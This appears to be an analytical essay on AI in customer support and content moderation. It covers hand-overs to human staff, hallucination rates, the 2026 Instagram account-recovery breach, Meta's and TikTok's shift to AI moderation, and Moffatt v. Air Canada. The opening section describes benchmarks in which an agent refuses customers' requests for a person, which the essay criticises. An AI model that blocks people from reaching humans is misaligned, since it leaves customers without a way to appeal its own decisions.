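Companies do not always want their AI to transfer customers who ask for a person. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test of AI agents in simulated customer service, includes a telephone company's policy that allows a transfer "if and only if" the agent cannot handle the request within the scope of its actions. The policy also tells the agent to try its best to solve the problem first. Under these rules, wanting to speak to a person is not a sufficient reason for a transfer. A developer who tunes an agent to do well under such a policy may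 end up with one that resists customers' requests for a person.

*XYEval* (2026) tests whether AI agents go along with bad advice. In one of its simulated conversations, a customer demands compensation for a flight that has already landed. The agent works out that the airline's policy forbids a refund and declines. The customer then insists on a supervisor, and the agent makes the transfer, which *XYEval* describes as unhelpful and counts as a failure.

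An AI that decides which customers can speak to a supervisor is judging disputes about its own decisions. If it wrongly refuses a transfer, the customer has no way to appeal. Transferring a customer to a supervisor who has to follow the same policy wastes only a few minutes. It would be safer for the company to allow the transfer and let staff answer the most urgent cases first, so that insistent customers don't delay help for someone whose phone number has been stolen.

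### When a rule applies

A fixed rule can protect customers who do not ask for a human. For example, a phone company could transfer to staff every chat in which a customer mentions a SIM card they did not order. Such a rule works the same way each time, and an auditor can read and test it. But it covers only dangers that someone anticipated, and only if the customer describes them in a way the software recognises.

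Some systems combine a model's judgment with fixed rules. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer service agent that uses signals from the conversation to identify possible hand-overs and fixed rules to determine whether to make them. The software tracks requests for clarification and requests for a person, so that a single keyword does not cause a transfer. It resets this record when the subject changes, which prevents an old request from affecting a new topic. However, a customer who asks for a person while discussing a lost signal, then moves on to a strange text message, may have to start asking again.

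Requiring two conditions to be met before transferring a customer to a member of staff makes sense for a late parcel, where needless transfers are the main problem. For suspected fraud or a threat to someone's life, any one condition should be enough, because missing a case is much worse than bothering a member of staff.

### When the model is unsure

A model that recognises the limits of its knowledge could catch problems that no rule covers. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that handle customers' questions on their own and pass them to people when confidence is low.

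The more a mistake would cost, the more readily an AI agent should hand a customer over to a person. Suppose a transfer costs £5 in staff time, the person always gets the answer right, and a wrong answer from the agent costs £50. Handing over is then worthwhile whenever the agent's chance of giving a wrong answer is above 5/50, or 10%. If a wrong answer costs £5,000, the threshold falls to 0.1%. The same agent should therefore hand over a possible fraud much more readily than a question about a parcel.

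Models' default escalation thresholds are not sensible. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) measured the thresholds models apply in practice and found large differences that neither a model's size nor its design could predict. Two sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of Chinese models, differed by 25 percentage points, and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differed by 38. A company that upgrades to a larger model from the same family could therefore unintentionally change how many customers reach its staff.

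Developers can correct this. The models in the study made nearly the best possible decisions when they reasoned at length and were given the costs of errors and human review. Additional training improved their decisions further, and the improvement carried over to other subjects. However, the tests were simpler than real service because they used predictions with only two possible answers and fixed, known costs. A support agent can also ask another question or choose between several teams.

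*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports promising results from an agent that questions customers and routes their cases. More than 90% of the customers it handed over to a person needed one (precision), and it handed over more than 90% of those who needed one (recall). Recall matters more for safety, and 90% still means that up to one in ten customers who need a person does not get one.

An agent's precision might be lower on an ordinary support line than in a test. If half the customers in a test need a person, an agent with 90% precision and 90% recall wrongly hands over 10% of the others. On a line where only 2% of customers need a person, that agent would hand over 116 of every 1,000 customers, of whom only 18 would need it. Managers who saw so many needless transfers might tighten the threshold and keep some of those 18 from reaching a person.

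### How often models guess

This kind of trigger fails when a model is wrong without any sign of doubt. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they guess by asking them factual questions on subjects that include business, law and health. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part.

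Leading models differ widely on this measure. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, compared with 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's newer models did no better in November, when Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

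A rate of 59% means that a model gives a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it doesn't get right, instead of declining or partly answering. A model that gets most questions right can therefore have a high rate but few wrong answers overall. Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, 79%. Its overall score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, implies that it gets about 12% wrong and declines or only partly answers about 9%. Gemini 4 Carbon gets 58% right and about 5% wrong, and declines or partly answers about 37%.

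The safer choice between Carbon and Fable depends on whether staff can take over. If skilled staff answer everything the model declines, customers will get fewer wrong answers with Carbon. If no staff are available, Fable will help more people than Carbon but will also mislead more than twice as many. A manager who looked only at containment would choose Fable in both cases.

Support agents usually look up answers in a company's documents, so they should guess less than these figures suggest. Guessing also depends partly on settings. Carbon's rate rises from 4% at medium effort to 11% at high effort. A model doesn't need to be powerful to admit ignorance, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small one, has a rate of only 8%. A company could run a similar test by asking the agent questions that its documents don't answer and counting how often it makes something up.

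### The Instagram account-recovery breach

The Instagram account thefts that became public around the start of June 2026 had a different cause. A fixed check failed, and the process included no person who might have noticed.

Meta launched an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram in March. Meta (2026) promised help at any hour, typically in under five seconds, with tasks such as resetting passwords. It was also starting to offer the assistant to people who could not log in, at first in selected cases in the United States and Canada. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* notes that Meta had marketed the assistant as an improvement in account security.

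The recovery tool could email a user a password reset link. Because of a bug, the system did not first check that the email address belonged to the account, and strangers were able to take over accounts whose owners had not turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

According to the notice in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach affected 20,225 people and began on 17 April, 44 days before Meta discovered it on 31 May. By then, instructions were circulating on Telegram. Attackers had posted pro-Iranian images and messages on the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official, according to Krebs on Security (2026). They had also taken short usernames, which can be resold for large sums.

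Meta switched off the tool on the day it discovered the breach. It also cancelled the reset links the faulty system had produced and made the owners of potentially affected accounts prove their identity before logging in. It then sent letters to state officials on 5 June, including *Incident Notification* (2026) to Nebraska's attorney general.

A few days later, *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026), a New York Times article based on internal documents, reported a higher figure of roughly 34,000 accounts affected by the flaw. This is consistent with the official notice, because the article adds that attackers breached about 20,000 of them. The attackers also changed the usernames of more than 3,500.

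The official number may be too high. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, reports that Meta notified "at least" 20,225 people. But Meta counted every account that had its password reset through the tool, lacked two-factor authentication and had probably been accessed. As SecurityWeek points out, some of these may have been owners recovering their own accounts. The changed usernames are a clearer sign of theft, since an owner just logging back in would have little reason to change the name. The number of stolen accounts is therefore probably between 3,500 and 20,225.

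### Whether the AI was at fault

Meta said in its letter that the tool "functioned as intended" and that a separate code path failed to verify email addresses because of a bug. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone also told The New York Times that the failure was in back-end checks, not the AI agent.

This explanation is plausible. If Meta is right, the chatbot passed on a request that other software should have rejected, and the hackers did not need to trick it, though many reports said they had. The breach would then be weak evidence of how easily language models can be tricked, because a web form connected to the same faulty check could have sent the same links.

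But customers depend on the whole service, and it doesn't matter to them which program contained the bug. Meta had let an automated system send out the means of taking over an account, and only one check protected people without two-factor authentication. When that check failed, it failed for everyone, which is a clear example of correlated error. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) contrasts this with a support worker who wrongly approves one fraudulent request.

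### Whether people would have prevented it

A staff member who could see the registered email address next to the new one might have asked why they differed. But a different address does not prove that someone is a thief, because many people need help after losing access to their old email account. Staff who heard this explanation all day would sometimes believe the wrong person. Ian Goldin, a security researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, said that attackers can manipulate human support workers into giving them access to accounts, just as they can manipulate chatbots.

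In July 2025 the American bleach maker Clorox sued Cognizant, the company that ran its IT help desk. Clorox alleged that in August 2023 a criminal phoned the help desk and obtained employees' login details without any proof of identity, and that the resulting cyberattack caused about $380 million in damage. Cognizant denied responsibility and said that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help desk services, not to manage its security.

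Human staff would probably have slowed the attackers down. If each request had taken a staff member ten minutes, 20,225 requests would have taken nearly 3,400 hours of conversation. An attack on that scale would have been expensive and easy to notice. Human staff might therefore have reduced the number of thefts considerably, even if they were no better than the software at recognising any single thief.

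A check that neither staff nor AI can waive would have protected accounts better than either. Two-factor authentication was such a check for the users who had it. Krebs on Security reports that the attackers said their method had failed against every account that used it, and that even a code sent by text message, the weakest form Instagram offers, would probably have stopped the attack.

### Whether people would have noticed sooner

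There may have been warnings. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a 404 Media report that, according to Telegram messages, the flaw had existed for several months. Jane Wong, a former Meta researcher, wrote publicly that someone else seemed to have changed her password. Staff who took calls from people like Wong might have realised there was a general problem with password resets, much as Sandy Ford noticed that too many doctors were asking for the same drug.

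Unlike Ford, each agent at a large company might have heard only one or two complaints and blamed a careless user. Software that counts complaints by subject would have a better chance of noticing the problem. Meta could also have set an even simpler alert for the first time the system sent a reset link to an unregistered address, since a working system would never have done that.

When Meta launched the support assistant, it described early tests in which an AI system stopped an account takeover by noticing a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. Meta said that each of these might look harmless to a human reviewer. Any monitoring of Instagram's recovery tool failed to stop these thefts for 44 days. People might have noticed them sooner, but better monitoring would probably have been faster and cheaper.

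### Whether people would have helped the victims

The case for a human tier is strongest after an account is stolen. The owner needs a person who can examine unusual evidence of identity, decide who is telling the truth and restore the username. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that users with stolen accounts said they had no way to escalate the problem to a human.

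Meta's emergency identity checks locked thieves out of many accounts at once, which a support team would have taken weeks to do through individual conversations. But Meta did not plan to notify all the affected users until 19 June, 19 days after the discovery, and it offered them no protection against identity theft. Switching off the tool was clearly right, but honest users who had been locked out of their accounts could no longer use it either.

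Bringing back Instagram's previous support would not have solved this. A security blog quoted by Krebs on Security called Instagram's human support notoriously poor and said recovering an account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticketing system. In a case handled by Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2024), an Instagram user complained in December 2023 that they had lost access to their account after an alleged hack and could not get a copy of their data. The settlement document is dated October 2024.

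The AI may have helped more people than the breach harmed. Meta told The New York Times that its automated support agents had increased the number of users in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts by 30% in 2025. If 100,000 people had recovered their accounts the year before, the increase would be 30,000, more than the 20,225 people in the official notice but fewer than the roughly 34,000 accounts in the later press report. Meta gave only the percentage, so the actual increase could be much larger or smaller. After the breach, Meta paused the password-recovery chat and left its other AI support running.

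Meta can keep using the AI for ordinary lockouts and still have people ready for the cases it cannot settle. If each of the 3,500 changed usernames took an hour to investigate, about 100 trained staff could finish them all in a working week.

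## Average accuracy and severe errors in content moderation

In March 2026, Meta launched its support assistant and announced that AI would take over much of its content moderation, the work of finding and removing posts that break a platform's rules. Software has long screened what people upload, while human reviewers, many of them employed by contractors, judge the unclear cases. Language models are now replacing many of those reviewers. The models make fewer mistakes than people on average, but whether users are safer also depends on how serious the remaining mistakes are.

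### Meta's results

The systems Meta had tested by March caught twice as much sexual solicitation that broke its rules as its review teams did, and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people into giving away their login details that no review team had caught. User reports of accounts impersonating the most frequently copied celebrities fell by more than 80%. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that the company compares each model with its most experienced reviewers and deploys it only once it consistently outperforms existing methods.

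The new systems also work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta previously covered about 80 languages. Because one figure counts people and the other counts languages, they do not show how many users gained. The gain may be greatest where human review was most limited. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, by a network of digital rights groups, describes the 2018 anti-Muslim violence in Sri Lanka, which reportedly killed three people and destroyed 232 homes. Consultants later hired by Meta found that Facebook had only two people to review posts in Sinhala, the country's main language. Even a mediocre model that read every Sinhala post might have caught more incitement than two people could.

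By November, Meta's newer systems were on average making 13% fewer mistakes than people and finding 10% more violations, according to a statement quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The value of finding 10% more depends on how many violations reviewers were missing. If reviewers found 80 of every 100 violations, the AI would find 88, and the number missed would fall from 20 to 12. If they found only 50, the AI would find 55, and the number missed would fall from 50 to 45.

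The average gain is much smaller than the gain for sexual solicitation. If Meta included sexual solicitation in the average, and that gain persisted, mistakes in all other areas combined must have fallen by less than 13%. In some areas, the AI may make more mistakes than people.

### Harm to moderators

Replacing moderators would also protect them. According to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from an Australian university, moderators for TikTok, YouTube and Meta have reported seeing material such as beheadings, child sexual abuse and people being skinned alive. A user can scroll past such a video, but a moderator has to watch to the end to decide which rule it breaks. Doctors diagnosed 140 former moderators from one contractor with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. At another contractor, some moderators became addicted to graphic content or drifted towards extreme views after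 reading hate speech and misinformation every day.

The 140 diagnoses are enough to show that the work can cause serious harm, but not how common the disorder is among moderators. Existing protections are limited. Meta lets reviewers blur images and remove the colour, but a recent Australian study questioned whether this works. Meta also agreed to provide counselling under a 2020 settlement in the United States, but counselling often comes after moderators have been harmed.

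A safety decision has to count harm to staff as well as to users, and AI clearly reduces the harm to staff. But it does not remove all of it, because people also label disturbing material to train the models. RMIT cites a 2023 Time magazine investigation, which found that Kenyan contractors earned less than $2 an hour labelling extreme content for an early version of ChatGPT.

The effect on the remaining reviewers depends on which cases they get. Meta plans to give AI the repetitive review of graphic content, which should greatly reduce how much of it people have to see. But if AI settles the easy cases and passes on the most disturbing ones, each remaining reviewer could spend more of the day on disturbing material. Meta could check this by comparing the hours each reviewer spends viewing graphic material before and after the change.

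### The pace of the change at Meta

In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that language models had taken over about half of the requests Meta used to send to human reviewers. Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. Summaries of the article disagree about when the models took over these requests. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* gives 2025, while the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) gives 2026. The later date fits better with Meta's own account, which in March 2026 still described its most advanced systems as in early tests.

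The newspaper's sources expected the change to save Meta billions of dollars a year. Meta disputed that cost was the motive and pointed to quality. It gave the same figures in June as in November: 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations found. Around June, it was also telling staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, so the figures may describe a different model from the one that now makes the decisions. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, insiders also thought Meta had too few measures of the models' performance, which the company denied.

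In November several employees told The Guardian that the change was going badly. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes one who described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. The same employee had several times tried to raise a problem with a moderation team and found that the whole team was gone, according to *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). In such cases, even a colleague who knows that a decision is wrong may be unable to get it changed, because no one is left to receive the report.

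The employees also said that the AI handles nuance poorly, especially outside English, and often removes harmless posts. One warned that automated systems can make mistakes at a greater scale because they work faster than people. Speed doesn't make individual decisions less accurate, and it means fewer people see the harmful posts that the AI correctly removes. But it also leaves less time to notice a mistake before it has affected thousands of users.

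Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The monthly rate in 2026 was about six times the 2025 rate. But the numbers do not show how many takedowns were wrong or whether AI was responsible, and more users may have known to contact the group in 2026.

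Meta replied that the same rules apply to everyone, that claims of political bias are baseless and that users can appeal. It also cited its average results. Those results do not contradict the employees, who were mostly describing difficult cases, because a system can handle most posts better than people do and still be worse at handling some, such as satire in Turkish.

### TikTok's cuts in Britain and Germany

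In August 2025 TikTok announced plans to lay off hundreds of people in London, putting at risk more than 400 jobs in trust and safety, the department responsible for moderation. Ali Law, its policy director for Northern Europe, told a committee of British MPs that AI, outside contractors and specialist teams would make moderation faster and more effective. The committee complained that TikTok had not shared the data or risk assessment behind this claim, according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs' concerns over AI moderation* (2025).

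Law also argued that the technology had improved. In an interview reported by Jacobs in *TikTok boss defends AI use*, Law said that older systems could recognise a knife, but newer ones can tell whether someone is using it to cook or to attack. TikTok introduces such models gradually, under human oversight, so that it can correct any that perform badly.

TikTok said the plan would concentrate the work at fewer sites worldwide. The committee said that relying more on AI "directly contradicts" the company's earlier emphasis on human moderators, according to The Independent. It also asked how the threatened jobs supported moderation and whether outside contractors would take over the work. Unions and online safety campaigners urged the committee in an open letter to investigate what the cuts would mean for online safety and workers' rights, according to Ripple Suicide Prevention's *MPs Urged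 to Stop TikTok Sacrificing Online Safety* (2025). The campaigners' support matters because, unlike the unions, they had no members' jobs to protect. TikTok could have answered the campaigners and the MPs by publishing what each affected team did and who would take over its work.

TikTok (2026) told the committee in April 2026 that it had removed about 2.8 million videos for misinformation in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 1.3 million a year earlier. The share it removed before anyone watched them rose from 80.1% to 93%. The number of removed videos that people had watched first therefore fell from about 258,000 to 196,000, even though total removals more than doubled. The share removed within a day also rose, from 87.8% to 93.7%, but the number that stayed up longer than a day increased from about 158,000 to 177,000.

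These are real improvements, but the figures cover only the videos that TikTok removed. They leave out harmful videos that nobody reports and the software never recognises. If a new system missed more of these videos, the share of removals that happened quickly could stay the same or even rise. The London cuts were still a proposal in mid-November 2025, so most of the figures describe TikTok before the change.

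TikTok planned to cut 150 trust and safety jobs and 15 live-streaming jobs from its 400-person workforce in Berlin. According to Eurofound (2025), an EU agency that tracks restructuring, it intended to give the work to AI or outside contractors. Staff went on strike in July 2025. In remarks published by ZNetwork, Hannah, a moderator in Berlin, said she recognised immediately when a video of thin bodies and weight-loss tips was glorifying eating disorders, but "an AI can't catch that".

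Hannah's example shows what is at stake, but "can't" is probably too strong. The European Federation of Journalists' *Germany* records the strikers' slogan, "We trained your machines, pay us what we deserve!" If a model has learned from the decisions of moderators like Hannah, it may recognise these videos too. TikTok could test this by giving the same German videos to the model and the Berlin team, and asking eating disorder specialists to judge the results.

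In the second quarter of 2026, TikTok removed more than 188 million videos, over 97% of them with automated technology. The remaining 3% was as many as 5.6 million videos, or about 62,000 a day. Lynda Ouazar, a former moderator, says in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) that human moderators protect the public from what the software misses. TikTok has nevertheless continued to cut trust and safety staff, including in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, according to *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (The Straits Times, 2026). It also plans to cut 300 jobs in Dublin, mostly in the same department.

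### Fewer mistakes but more severe ones

A moderation system can become more accurate on average and also more dangerous. For example, a hypothetical platform makes one million moderation decisions a week. Most of its mistakes are minor, such as removing a joke or leaving up an advertisement for fake trainers. A few are severe, such as leaving up a post in which a teenager says goodbye before a suicide attempt.

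| | Human reviewers | AI |
|---|---|---|
| All mistakes | 10,000 | 8,700 |
| Minor mistakes | 9,990 | 8,650 |
| Severe mistakes | 10 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 99.00% | 99.13% |

The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes, the same improvement as in Meta's tests, but five times as many severe ones. This could happen if it learned from millions of examples of spam but very few of veiled suicide notes. Another AI with the same average could reduce severe mistakes from ten to two, so the average alone isn't enough to tell whether an AI will make more severe mistakes or fewer.

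Switching to the AI prevents 1,340 minor mistakes a week but causes 40 more severe ones. The switch is worthwhile only if a severe mistake is less than 33.5 times as bad as a minor one. Few people would accept one more missed suicide note to keep 34 jokes from being wrongly removed, so this platform has become more dangerous even though its accuracy has improved.

Wrongful removals can be severe errors too. During a war, a platform might mistake a warning about which road is under fire for violent content and remove it. A company that counts only harmful posts left online would miss these errors, and could make them more common by telling the AI to remove anything doubtful.

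### Small languages and sudden events

Average accuracy can also improve while accuracy in some languages gets worse. Suppose that 950,000 of the platform's weekly decisions concern posts in major languages and 50,000 concern posts in smaller ones, and that human reviewers get 1% wrong in both groups. The AI gets 0.7% wrong in the major languages and 4.1% wrong in the smaller ones, which comes to 6,650 and 2,050 mistakes, or 8,700 in total. That is again 13% fewer mistakes overall, but about four times as many for speakers of smaller languages.

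Human moderation may be much worse in smaller languages than in this example. APC describes a 2024 investigation that submitted 22 advertisements to Meta containing abuse of Muslims and calls to kill them, in Hindi, Gujarati, Kannada, Bengali and English. Meta approved 14, and another three after minor changes. This was before Meta announced the new systems, so an AI that stopped half of the advertisements would have done better than the arrangement it replaced. Meta therefore needs to compare AI and people separately in each language, without assuming that either is adequate.

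Aswad, Carozza and colleagues chair the Oversight Board, a body of human rights experts that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, they ask Meta to publish results of this kind. They welcome the possible benefits of AI moderation, including better moderation in languages with few resources and less harm to reviewers. But they warn that AI still has trouble with sarcasm and coded language and may not keep up with fast-moving crises. They also want to see how it performs across cultures and conflict zones.

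Crises are difficult for moderation models because they learn from past examples. In July 2024 an attacker killed three girls in Southport, in northern England, and false rumours about the attacker's identity helped start riots. According to TikTok's *Follow-ups from 25 February oral evidence session* (2025), the company brought together more than 100 people from ten teams to direct its moderators. These teams oversaw the removal of tens of thousands of videos and comments. Neither a model nor a moderator would have known in advance that the name in the rumours was false, but the teams could find out and tell everyone.

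Language models may adapt faster than human moderators, because a company can add an instruction about a new rumour and apply it to every post at once. The company still needs people to notice the rumour, establish that it is false and write the instruction. If it has dismissed those people, the model may keep applying outdated rules.

Such a failure would barely change the yearly average. Suppose an AI normally gets 0.87% of decisions wrong, but gets 10% wrong for two days after an attack. If it makes the same number of decisions every day, its yearly error rate rises only to 0.92%, still below the human reviewers' 1%. To find this problem, the company would have to measure errors in the first hours and days after major events.

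### The same mistake in thousands of posts

Two systems can also make the same number of mistakes on average but distribute them very differently. Suppose 40,000 people post a protest slogan that resembles a threat. If each human reviewer independently has a 1% chance of mistaking it for a threat, they will wrongly remove about 400 posts. A single model is likely to treat nearly all the posts the same way. If it has a 1% chance of misclassifying such a slogan, it will also remove about 400 posts per slogan on average, but it will remove nearly all 40,000 posts for about one slogan in a hundred and almost none for the others.

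A few hundred scattered removals would be unfair to the people affected, but the protest could continue. Removing all 40,000 posts could silence one side of a dispute just before an election. Correlated errors therefore matter even when average accuracy is high. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* warns that algorithms can reinforce existing biases or favour one side of an ideological divide, in systems that already operate at massive scale.

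Human reviewers also make correlated mistakes, because they follow the same written rules and often attend the same training. If the rules wrongly define the slogan as a threat, most reviewers will remove it. But some may object, and a supervisor who hears the same objection from several people has a reason to check the rule. A company that relies on a model can get a similar warning by tracking sudden increases in removals of near-identical posts, and can pause those removals until someone has looked at the posts.

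Appeals protect users against a repeated mistake only if the reviewer is likely to see the case differently. If the same model hears the appeal with the same information, it will probably repeat its error. In Reason's model, the holes in the two slices would line up. According to ifeng, people have usually handled users' appeals at Meta, and heise reports that their past decisions helped train the company's language models. If Meta also automates these appeals, it will lose an independent check and a source of corrections for later models.

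### Finding rare mistakes

The hypothetical platform could easily miss the increase in severe mistakes even if it audited its decisions. If auditors randomly sample 100,000 human decisions and 100,000 AI decisions, they will find about 1,000 human mistakes and 870 AI mistakes, which is strong evidence that the AI is better on average. But they will find only about one severe mistake by people and five by the AI. If both were equally prone to severe mistakes, a split at least that uneven would still occur by chance about one time in five.

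A smaller sample containing only posts that involve a serious danger, such as a threat of violence, a suicide note or the sexual abuse of a child, would be much more informative. Suppose that 1,000 of the weekly decisions concern such posts and that all the severe mistakes occur among them. Suppose also that people get 1% of these decisions wrong and the AI gets 5% wrong. If both judge 2,000 such posts, people will make about 20 severe mistakes and the AI about 100, which is too large a gap to attribute to chance.

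The platform cannot let the AI choose these posts, because it would leave out the dangers it fails to recognise. Better sources include police requests, reports from suicide prevention charities and specialists' own searches. Auditors should also examine random samples of posts that the AI left online, giving extra weight to widely viewed posts because a threat can do more harm when more people see it.

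Meta already compares its models with experienced reviewers, so it probably has much of the necessary data. To show whether severe mistakes have increased, it could publish how many posts it tested for each language and type of danger, and how many of those the AI and the human reviewers each got wrong. It could also list the largest groups of mistakes with the same cause. Publishing exact weaknesses might help people evade the system, but Meta could give those details to independent auditors and release the totals.

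### When reviewers went home in 2020

In March 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic led YouTube and Facebook to send many of their reviewers home and rely more heavily on software. The companies' own reports show that they ran into opposite problems.

YouTube chose to accept more wrongful removals to reduce the amount of harmful content online. It removed about 11.4 million videos between April and June 2020, compared with about 6.1 million in the previous quarter. In an August 2020 post, the company said it had accepted lower accuracy in sensitive areas such as violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

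Appeals doubled, and the share that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. YouTube had kept enough people to handle appeals, and they restored roughly 160,000 videos. Creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals, so the number of mistakes may have been higher. But the success rate cannot be applied to removals that weren't appealed, because creators whose videos clearly broke the rules had less reason to appeal. Later that year, YouTube brought back more human reviewers.

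At Facebook, some of the most dangerous content became harder to catch. According to its enforcement report for the same quarter, the company took action on about 911,000 posts about suicide and self-injury, down from 1.7 million in the previous quarter. On Instagram the number fell by almost 80%, from about 1.3 million to 275,000. Facebook attributed the decline to having fewer reviewers. Reviewers had been judging this content, and their decisions also helped the software find copies of the same images.

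During the same months, the number of hate speech posts Facebook acted on rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million, partly because it had extended automated detection to more languages. Someone who looked only at the total for these two categories would have seen a large increase and missed that enforcement against self-harm content had fallen by nearly half.

Instagram's removals of self-harm content returned to about 1.3 million in the following quarter, as Facebook recovered some of its review capacity. This suggests that much of the content had been there during the drop, although people may also have posted less about self-harm. Facebook also had too few reviewers to offer its usual appeals, so its appeal figures for that spring cannot show how many removals were wrong.

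The staffing changes may not explain all of the experiment's results, because the pandemic also changed what people posted and how much time they spent online, and both companies changed their priorities. The companies also had only days to prepare, whereas Meta is introducing its new systems over several years. The results are therefore good evidence of what can go wrong in a hurried replacement, but weaker evidence about a planned one.

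Many people expected the change to be temporary. In April 2020 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argued that automated moderation should be transparent and easy to appeal. Two of its staff returned to the subject in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026).

### From classifiers to language models

In 2020, platforms' moderation software consisted mostly of classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to estimate how likely a post is to break a rule. A classifier trained on hate speech may flag a post for containing a slur even when the writer is quoting an attacker. A language model can take account of the whole post and the conversation around it, and it can follow a written policy. If the policy changes, the model can follow the new version without being trained on thousands of new examples. Error rates from 2020 are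 therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the models in use in 2026.

Some lessons from 2020 still apply to companies that moderate with language models. A company has to decide how sure it must be before removing a post, and if it removes posts when it is less sure, it will need more people to handle appeals. It also needs reliable human judgments to test the model against, especially for self-harm and child abuse, where mistakes matter most.

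Meta reported in 2025 that language models were surpassing human performance in selected policy areas (WYSU, 2025). But people still did better in an outside comparison from the same year, *AI vs. Human Moderators*. Adi Levi and colleagues at Zefr, an advertising technology company, asked people and several models to identify videos that advertisers might want to avoid. On a scale that penalises both missed videos and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, human reviewers scored 0.98 and the best model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 0.91 at a far lower cost.

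These results may conflict because the tasks and the reviewers differed. Zefr used trained reviewers on a limited set of videos, while Meta's reviewers must apply many rules to an enormous range of posts. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also much weaker than the models of late 2026. The study is useful mainly as a warning that whether AI is "better than humans" depends on which humans it is compared with and how much time they had.

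Another 2025 study, *Model-Dependent Moderation* by Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes of the University of Pennsylvania, tested seven automated systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups of people. The systems often disagreed about whether the same sentence was hateful, and they disagreed more about some groups than others. When Meta moves from Gemini to Muse Spark, it could therefore change which groups it protects, even if its rules stay the same and both models have the same average accuracy.

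Meta would need to repeat its tests by language, severity and group each time it changes models. It can do this for less common languages while it employs reviewers who speak them. Once their contracts end, Meta may be unable to tell whether a new model performs worse than the reviewers did.

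## Accountability when no person handled the case

If a new model does perform worse, someone will lose an account, a benefit or a refund because of its mistakes. When a clerk makes such a mistake, the customer or the clerk's manager can ask the clerk to explain it. There may be no clerk to ask if software made the mistake, but the organisation that runs the software may still be able to explain it.

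Accountability has four parts: someone can give reasons for a decision, someone can correct the result, someone bears the consequences, for instance by paying compensation or losing a job, and someone inside the organisation can refuse to carry out a harmful decision or report it. An organisation can keep some of these parts while losing others. Suppose a council's software wrongly stops a tenant's housing benefit. A clear letter gives the tenant reasons, but the tenant may still lose the flat if nobody can restart the payments in time. A court might order compensation a year later, after the flat has been let to another family.

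### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Consequences are the easiest part of accountability to keep, because the law can hold a company liable for a mistake that no employee made. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought flights both ways and applied for the reduction within a week, but Air Canada refused.

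In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept. A person had admitted the mistake but had not put it right, and Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers ruled that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers need not check one part of a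 website against another. Moffatt was awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

The ruling is not a strong precedent. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court, and the legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also defended itself badly, relying on contract terms it never showed the tribunal. Still, Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the result as a small step from earlier law, which already held people liable for their pre-programmed tools.

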